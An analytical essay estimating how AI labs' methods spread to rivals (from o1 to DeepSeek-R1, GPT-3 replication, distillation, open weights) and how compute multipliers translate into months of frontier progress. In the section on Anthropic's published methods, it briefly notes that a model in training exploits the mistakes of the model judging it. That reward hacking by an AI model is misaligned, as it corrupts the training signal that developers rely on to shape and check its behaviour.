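A lab can speed up its rivals even without alarming them, because they can learn how it built its models. Diffusion, the spread of one lab's methods to others, happens through papers, staff who change jobs, products that rivals study, model outputs that rivals train on, and models that anyone can download. Diffusion advances the frontier when it helps the lab that sets the next capability record to set it sooner, and the lab that found the method then caused part of the advance. A method that only helps a lab a year behind to close half the gap leaves the frontier where it was.

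### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI knew how to train reasoning models well before it released one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, who works at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, traces the project behind the model, Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI kept it secret for about ten months.

OpenAI disclosed little when it released o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) mentions large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also says the model learns to use a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI hid that text from users, partly for competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison interpreted this as OpenAI not wanting rivals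 to train on the text.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, along with the recipe. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from a model it already had, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right and in the required format, and training then favoured the attempts that did better than the rest of their group. The weight on attempt i is

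A_i = (r_i − average of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r_i is its reward. If only correctness counts and four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody showed the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work. This early version mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added several thousand example conversations, a reward for sticking to one language, and a further round of training for general helpfulness.

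Copying is slower than the 130 days suggest, because DeepSeek's researchers had published part of the method, the training algorithm GRPO, in early 2024, before o1 came out. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, said in 2025 that he had heard from a source he considered credible that OpenAI's staff mistakenly thought other leading companies had already worked out something similar to o1. By his account, those companies were well behind. This would make o1's release more consequential, since it would have sped up OpenAI's rivals far more than OpenAI expected when it released the model. Greenblatt also concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, given the press reports and rumours about the project.

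This is second-hand, and Greenblatt doesn't name his source. Buck has also heard that OpenAI misjudged its rivals, but he and Greenblatt are colleagues and may well have heard it from the same person. The public dates are consistent with the story, since no rival released a comparable model during the ten months of rumours and several did soon afterwards.

It's unclear what rivals learned from the release, because OpenAI never explained its method. People who discussed Greenblatt's post suggested that rivals learned more from using the model than from the announcement, and that companies hadn't tried hard to copy the method until they saw how good the results were. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once someone had shown it was possible. If that is right, a lab that announces a model's results but withholds the model, as Anthropic did with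 Claude Mythos Preview, still gives rivals a reason to try, but they can't study the model.

OpenAI's effect depends on how close other labs already were to building a reasoning model. If DeepSeek would have needed a year from September 2024 without o1 as proof that the approach worked, the release brought R1 forward by nearly eight months. If DeepSeek had already done most of the work, the gain might be a few weeks. Google's case matters more than DeepSeek's for the frontier, because Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the record six and a half months after o1-preview. Nobody has published when Google began working on reasoning models.

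### What a paper gives away

OpenAI published GPT-3's method in detail in May 2020, but rivals still took a long time to reproduce it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, traces the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out, but kept it private for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt at an exact replica, took 23 months and scored about 2% lower on average.

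| | GPT-3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| How long OpenAI held it back | About 4 months | About 10 months |
| What OpenAI disclosed | Design and training settings | The general idea |
| Comparable model from a rival | 7 months (Gopher) | At most 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Comparable model with downloadable weights | 23 months, on application (OPT-175B) | At most 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) |

The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models that large. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final training run and $49 million including experiments. By 2022, better chips and public software had cut these costs to about $1.7 million and $6 million for Meta. Published instructions and code mattered less. Cottier guesses that publishing every training setting saves a copier about 8% of the compute, and that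 the lack of public training code delayed Meta by only two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent collective with far less money, by two months.

Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped copiers most. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but according to Cottier they lacked the insight that such models are very useful and improve predictably with scale. As with o1, knowing that the method worked seems to have helped more than knowing its details. The shorter delay for o1 doesn't establish that ideas now spread faster, though, because copying GPT-3 meant paying for a huge training run from scratch, while DeepSeek could build on a strong model it had already trained.

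Cottier also tried to estimate when the industry would have expected a model like GPT-3, which is close to the T_without of the first section. He took three estimates:

- The average trend in training compute put such a model 25 months later than GPT-3 actually came out.
- The same trend put it two months later if he allowed for the usual scatter above the line.
- A researcher at an AI safety lab told him that GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large models about a year early.

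He weighted these 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives an estimate of 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, because two readings of the same trend differ by almost two years. He separately guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the Gopher team had already begun scaling up, and that GPT-3 added an organisational push.

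Future founders of Anthropic led the work on GPT-3, so they deserve credit for some of the months by which it came early. Cottier thinks it most likely came early because OpenAI was willing to pay for a bigger training run than anyone else, which would give OpenAI's managers and funders some of the credit too.

He was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less from then on, as OpenAI clearly did with o1. The most detailed recipe for a reasoning model came from DeepSeek, a follower.

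### Staff and gossip

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that published papers leave out. Cottier estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with very large models to build something like GPT-3, which the people who built GPT-3 had. One commenter on his study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding, because much of the GPT-3 team had moved there. If so, Anthropic took about a year after GPT-3's publication to match it. Meta took nearly two.

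Staff also share information without changing companies. Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data, and following them cuts the compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of three. DeepMind's paper can't have given the two companies much, whether they found the laws themselves or heard about them. Anthropic also wouldn't have held back its main rivals by keeping the laws secret, although the paper presumably helped smaller labs.

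Buck thinks that access to one company's private information would be about as useful to him as learning now what he would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months, and the staff he asked gave a similar median. But he is judging what would help him make AI safer, and he already hears more than most outsiders. A rival that wants to copy a training method needs the commercial details that he considers least important, so it probably needs longer than that.

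Staff moves don't consistently help the labs that are behind. Epoch AI notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but also from universities to the richest labs. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The best-paid jobs are at the companies that set capability records, so staff moves may do more to spread methods among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic than to help other labs catch up.

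### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires only access to the stronger model, not a paper or a former employee. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

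DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on R1's outputs, starting from a family of models called Qwen2.5. Their scores fall as they get smaller, and how fast depends on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
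| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lost almost a third of it on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. It tentatively concludes that a copier who wants broad ability can cut compute several-fold.

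If distillation makes compute go four times as far, that is a large gain, but many followers have a bigger gap to close. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and a fourfold gain would only reduce a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times. A copier also has to wait for the stronger model to come out and then train its own, while the leader keeps working. Epoch AI suggests three months as a plausible length for a new training run. Good reasoning also seems to require the model to learn by trial and error, as R1 did, and not just from another model's examples.

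Distillation therefore helps a follower catch up but does little to help it pass the model it copies, so it contributes almost nothing to Anthropic's advance at the frontier. Anthropic's share of the help to followers may also be small, because without Claude they could train on OpenAI's outputs and lose only what Claude does better. Distillation can also make the capability gap between open and closed models smaller than the gap in methods. As Buck points out, a follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs can come close on capability while its own methods are further behind.

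### Downloadable models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model spreads with almost no delay. Anyone with enough hardware could run, study or modify DeepSeek's R1 on the day it came out. R1's release also led other companies to publish their models. Baidu had committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek.

The leading labs can download these models too. Epoch AI argues that open publication therefore does little to close a tenfold compute gap, since the richer labs can apply the same methods with ten times the compute. But open publication also means that a company that never sets a record could still advance the frontier. The deletion exercise gave DeepSeek an advance of zero, but the true figure is above zero if R1's recipe saved a record-setting lab some experiments, which outsiders can't tell.

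Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it contributes to this channel only when someone distils Claude into an open model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that open models have often matched closed ones in less than a year, but that leading companies may be able to keep some innovations from spreading. If they do, followers would catch up more slowly, though they would still gain from cheaper chips and from what the rest of the field publishes.

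### What Anthropic gave away on purpose

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles and developers train on its judgements instead of people's. DeepSeek did something similar for R1. To make the model more helpful, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, repeated each comparison four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For safety it used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. AI feedback was common by then, so DeepSeek may not have taken the idea from Anthropic.

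DeepSeek used automatic checks instead of AI feedback for mathematics and code, because a model in training learns to exploit the mistakes of the model that judges it. So R1 became a strong reasoner without the kind of method Anthropic had published, though DeepSeek did use that kind of method to make R1 more pleasant and safer to use. This is only one model, but it suggests that Constitutional AI spread widely without advancing the frontier much.

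Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting models to outside tools such as files and databases. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, announced their support in March and April 2025, within five months of the release. The protocol made models more useful to businesses, which may have brought the industry some money sooner, but it didn't make them better at mathematics or programming. Anthropic wanted rivals to adopt it, because a standard is worth more when everyone uses it, so its spread doesn't show how fast they could copy something Anthropic would rather keep to itself.

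Rivals can learn more from a lab's products than from its methods, and sooner. Once a rival sees that customers want a product, it can often build its own version on a model it already has, as Google did with Bard. Claude Code probably did more than any of Anthropic's papers to interest other companies in coding agents. This kind of imitation mostly changes what labs build, but it could advance the frontier if they then put more research into the same skill.

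### An equation for diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines all these channels in one term. He is asking how long a leading country could pause AI development before a rival caught up, and he assumes that

follower's progress in a month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In his full version the follower's own research speeds up as its compute and its models improve, and diffusion stops if it overtakes. He arrives at a δ of 10.6%, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

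We can try this on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, and a follower keeps pace six months behind, which is a gap of seven points. Diffusion gives it 0.106 × 7 = 0.74 points a month, so its own research must supply the other 0.42. Now the leader stops:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
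|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The follower catches up after nine and a half months, although it was only six months behind, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The general formula is

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the monthly gain from diffusion divided by the monthly gain from own research when the leader stops, here 1.75. In Gan's own scenario, where more of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, catching up takes 12 months.

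The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much a follower gains by learning from a single release. Claude Fable 5 raised the record by 0.8 points and held it for 86 days, or 2.8 months. At Gan's rate, a follower would gain 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.106 × 2.8)) from learning over that period, which is about 0.2 points, or five days of progress. This excludes the effect of anything the follower does in response to the competitive threat.

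Gan chose δ to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, rather than measuring it. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a lag of four months would mean that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months would mean 58%. The follower in his model is a rival country in a future period of very fast progress, and the leader never learns from it, which is hard to reconcile with R1.

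A constant share per month also fits the history of reasoning models poorly. Rivals seem to have learned little during the ten months when OpenAI kept its method secret, and a great deal in the four months after. δ therefore depends partly on what the leader chooses to release. If the leader in the example above halved δ, perhaps by hiding its model's reasoning and restricting access, the catch-up time would grow from nine and a half months to nearly twelve.

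## How is a lab's contribution expressed as extra compute?

How far a training method advances the frontier when it spreads between labs depends on how useful it is, but a method has no benchmark score or release date of its own. Researchers usually measure its value by how much compute it saves. If a new method lets a lab reach the same capability with half the training compute, it is equivalent to doubling the lab's chips. Researchers can then measure methods and chips in the same unit and convert either into months.

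### Compute multipliers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If a lab uses 10^26 operations and its methods are three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 operations relative to last year's methods.

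Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls that factor of three a compute multiplier. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a hypothetical example in which a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A 2x multiplier would let a lab reach 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers, most around 1.2x, some around 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x.

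Amodei argues that companies spend the whole saving from a multiplier on a smarter model instead of making models cheaper, because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. A lab with a 2x multiplier therefore builds the model that would otherwise have needed twice the compute, and this is how a saving moves the frontier.

Amodei used the idea to argue that DeepSeek-V3, the cheap model underneath R1, was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about 2x in compute behind the American models of a year earlier. Together, these guesses imply that a cost eight times lower than theirs would be on trend. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but if his guesses are right, DeepSeek was not ahead of other labs despite V3's low cost.

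### From a multiplier to months

Suppose that the effective compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor of G every year. After t years, the industry has G^t times as much as today. A lab that finds a multiplier of m today already has the effective compute that everyone else will reach when G^t = m. Solving for t and converting to months gives

months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(G)

G is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, G is 15, and a 2x multiplier is worth 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 15 = 3.1 months. The 5x is a round-number assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1x a year for notable models, which would raise the value of a 9x multiplier from 9.7 months to 10.5.

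The table keeps compute growth at 5x and varies how fast methods improve:

| Multiplier | Methods 2x a year (G = 10) | 3x (G = 15) | 6x (G = 30) | 10x (G = 50) | 20x (G = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.4 months | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 9x | 11.5 months | 9.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Because of the logarithms, only a very large multiplier is worth many months, and a big error in G changes the answer only moderately. Raising the estimate of growth from methods from 2x to 20x a year only halves the number of months.

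The formula also relies on capability rising by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor. Fogelson and colleagues describe some evidence for this, including the strong correlation between the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of compute. If this relationship holds, then at 14 points a year and a G of 15, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 points.

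### Why the months are an upper limit

In this formula, rivals make up for the missing method only by waiting for their effective compute to grow, but they might also find the method themselves. If a rival would have found a 9x method four months later, the lab that found it first advanced the frontier by at most four months, even if the formula gives a larger number.

For example, the formula values the threefold saving from the Chinchilla scaling laws at 4.9 months, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the laws, so DeepMind's paper barely advanced those two companies. Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, which suggests that such overlap is common, although he doesn't say how often they find the same ones.

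A multiplier also applies only to its owner's compute. Suppose a lab starts with half the leader's chips and equally good methods. A 2x multiplier brings it level with the leader without advancing the frontier. A 3x multiplier gives it 1.5 times the leader's effective compute, which advances the frontier by 1.8 months rather than the 4.9 that the formula gives for 3x.

The formula applies to chips as well as methods, and the chips a lab uses can cancel part of its contribution. Suppose four labs split a fixed chip supply equally. If one had never existed, the other three would each have a third more compute, which is worth 1.3 months. The fourth lab would therefore need methods about 1.33 times as good as its rivals' to make up for the chips it used. In practice, large orders lead manufacturers to build more factories, so this offset is probably smaller for a lab that has existed for several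 years.

### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg wrote in August 2025, values the method behind OpenAI's o1. Ho and Berg asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point, would have needed to match it. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) They proceeded as follows:

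1. They took OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve that relates pre-training compute to the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.
2. They found the point on the curve with o1's score and read off the compute that a model of the older kind would need to get there.
3. They divided that compute by GPT-4o's.

The estimate was about 9x, although they think o1's actual training used less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o's. At a G of 15, a 9x multiplier equals 9.7 months of progress.

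The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check on the compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 scored 12.7 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the rate that began with the reasoning models themselves, that gap equals 10.9 months, close to the compute estimate. At the 6 points a year that older models had been gaining, it equals 25 months, so the two methods agree only at the faster rate.

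Ho and Berg tried the same calculation on Claude. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is plausible because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. Their central estimate was again about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. At a G of 15, that range is equivalent to 0 to 20 months.

Some of the gain also comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg estimate that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so a 10x gain would be roughly 3x from each. Users pay for the longer thinking every time, whereas a lab pays for a larger training run once, so describing the gain as "equivalent to 9x the compute"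 leaves out a recurring cost.

The multiplier also depends on the test. With its longest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. The gains were also very small in creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg think their estimate may be too low because other improvements in methods over the same period could have distorted the curve.

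The Claude case also shows why a lab can have a large compute multiplier without advancing the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, after both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Even if Anthropic's reasoning training was worth 10x compute to its own model, it didn't bring forward a method that two other companies had already used publicly, and the model didn't set a record on the index. OpenAI has a much better claim to some of the 9.7 months.

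### The "secret sauce" study

Outsiders can't list the multipliers a lab has found, because labs keep most of them secret. But they can estimate the multipliers' combined effect by checking whether a lab's models score higher than their training compute predicts. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated each model's compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

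They fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which counts a rise from 90% to 95% as larger than a rise from 50% to 55% because it is harder. The estimate of β is 0.789, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect captures improvements in methods that all developers shared, across three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others in every period, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

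Dividing an effect by β turns it into compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The last period's effect is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) = 7.5. A developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than a developer in early 2023. Measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, that is about 3.5x a year. The effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so the equation puts all of this progress before mid-2024, but the errors are large enough that some of it could have come later.

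The study compares each company with a group of small developers. It gives factors of 2.3x for DeepSeek and about 60x for Microsoft, and the same formula turns the published coefficients for the other companies into factors:

| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2x |
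| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60x |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 61x |

Anthropic's 8.7x is measured against small developers, who would not have set the next record if Anthropic had disappeared, so it does not mean that Anthropic advanced the frontier by nine or ten months. OpenAI would have been more likely to set that record, and by this estimate it used compute about 1.2 times as efficiently as Anthropic. Anthropic's 1.4x lead over Google is equivalent to about a month and a half.

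Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 61 largest models from major developers. These companies ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them were wider. OpenAI was 1.8 times as efficient as Anthropic, and Anthropic was 2.3 times as efficient as Google, a lead worth 3.6 months. The study therefore provides no evidence that Anthropic's methods were ahead of the best rival's in this period.

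Even the 8.7x is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage, since an interval of two standard errors either way runs from about a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to just over 400 times it. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from β. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI train with far more compute than small developers do, so a slight change in β moves all three factors together. Comparisons among the three are therefore less uncertain than the factors themselves.

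Those comparisons also rely on guessed data. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how much compute they use, and the only source the researchers knew of for large closed models was LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates model sizes. They took figures for 16 models from it, and any error in those figures directly changes the factor. If Claude models used half as much compute as the website guessed, Anthropic's 8.7x becomes about 17x, and if they used twice as much, it becomes about 4.3x. Either change is larger than the difference between Anthropic's factor and OpenAI's.

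The largest factors in the table probably reflect small models more than better methods for building large ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on text written by larger models. Epoch AI points out that studies of this kind count the small model's compute but not that of the large model that wrote its training text. Training on such text is a form of distillation, which does little to advance the frontier, so even a lab with a 60x factor may not have advanced it at all.

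Many of the 809 models are also modified versions of other models in the set or share a base model with them. The leaderboard that supplied most of them has 770 models built on just 211 base models. Within a developer's range, the model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th. That gap is much bigger than the one between most of the companies in the table, so we can infer little about a company's next model from its factor.

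MMLU-Pro measures academic knowledge, whereas Claude is particularly strong at agentic work such as programming. On a test of competition mathematics, the shared gain is 11x instead of 7.5x, and the spread between models is 186x instead of 41x. The researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while thinking. The study therefore doesn't measure Anthropic's contribution in the period when Claude became a strong coding agent.

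### How much of the frontier is just compute?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared methods added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's methods and Meta's added 0.3. GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did, which subtracted 1.3. Compute's share of the score rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5.

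The comparison exaggerates the role of compute because Llama 2 wasn't at the frontier. It came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 came out 19 months after Llama 2 and used about 5,000 times as much compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time. Most of the 5,000x is the difference between a mid-sized downloadable model and one of the largest anyone had trained.

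The researchers repeated the comparison without the guessed figures, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best late model. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between the two scores, or about four-fifths. So the main result holds, at least for models that don't reason before answering.

If compute matters this much, a lab advances the frontier mostly by raising money and buying chips. Cottier thinks this is how OpenAI built GPT-3 early. Methods would then be a small part of Anthropic's effect on the frontier, and estimates based on its research would miss most of that effect. Including the ten reasoning models lowers the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, but compute is still the largest factor.

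### Why multipliers don't simply multiply

Multiplying together the compute gains from each of a lab's methods can overstate its total contribution. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error in predicting text it hadn't seen. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicted a total of 21.7x, but combining the changes in one model gave 7.9x.

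At a G of 15, the predicted gain is worth 13.6 months, but the actual gain is worth 9.2. Improvements overlap, perhaps because two of them fix the same weakness. Adding up the months for each method a lab had announced would overestimate the total for the same reason.

Multipliers from different studies are even harder to combine, because each has its own baseline. Anthropic's 8.7x compares it with small developers on a knowledge test, while the 10x for Claude's reasoning training compares a Claude model with an older Claude model on science and mathematics. Multiplying them gives 87x, or nearly 20 months, which doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over anyone.

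A single method's multiplier can also vary with model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves gives a multiplier of about 77x at 2017 compute levels, and 352x for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at 2023 levels.

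Most of the measured progress in methods may therefore come from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale. The researchers reconstruct a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023 and attribute 88% of it, in logarithmic terms, to the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla laws, both of which help more at larger scale. The estimate extrapolates the curves well beyond the largest models they trained. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total a great deal, and they warn that more careful tuning might narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

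If they are right, a published method most helps the labs with the most chips, so a paper that Anthropic publishes could help OpenAI more than it helps a start-up. New methods also become hard to judge. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, and others presumably do the reverse. A multiplier measured on a small test model can therefore be too high or too low for a record-setting one.

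### How fast do methods improve?

Converting a contribution to months requires a yearly rate of improvement in methods, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), one of the earliest estimates, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Estimates for language models are higher, and the highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI development.

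| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 3x (interval 1.5x to 64x) | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5x | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023 to 2025 |
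| Amodei | About 4x | A guess, January 2025 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 6x (2x to 50x) | Mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho's guess (2026) | 10x (2x to 50x) | All training, including reasoning |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Matching an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 |

Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around 3x to 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, which imply that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is Amodei's guess, one comes from the pre-training of models up to 2023, and one comes from the falling price of using models.

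Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis tracks the smallest training run that has reached that level so far and fits a line through these runs. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers learn from the leaders. The formula requires the frontier rate, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on how well old methods would have worked with today's compute.

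The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* vary too much to support a precise figure, ranging from 2x a year to nearly 30,000x. A critic objected in the comments that models such as Grok 3 had used enormous compute to make up for poor methods, which exaggerated the progress of anyone who later matched them. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic also thought that developers tune newer models more to the benchmarks, but he still forecast that the compute needed for a given capability level would fall by nearly 13x in the following year. MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an interval from 2x to 200x.

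Ho reaches his 10x differently, by raising the usual estimates to allow for post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reasoning training), which most of them barely cover. He is unsure of the figure and expects his answer to vary from day to day. He also doubts what it means. At 10x a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain and larger scale some of the rest.

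Ho's earlier estimate of 3x assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this could make the estimate of yearly growth up to nine times too high. If labs with better methods also tend to use more compute, a statistical analysis can confuse the effects of the two. The assumption also makes the estimate a poor starting point for measuring how far one lab advanced the frontier, since that question only arises because labs differ.

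The multiplier and G need to cover the same kinds of progress. The 3x rate covers only pre-training, while the 9x multiplier for reasoning comes from post-training. Combining them gives 9.7 months for o1's method, but assumes the industry improves only its pre-training. Ho's 10x rate covers both and gives 6.7 months. The 6.7-month estimate is more consistent, although the 1x to 100x range for reasoning training affects the result far more than the choice of G.

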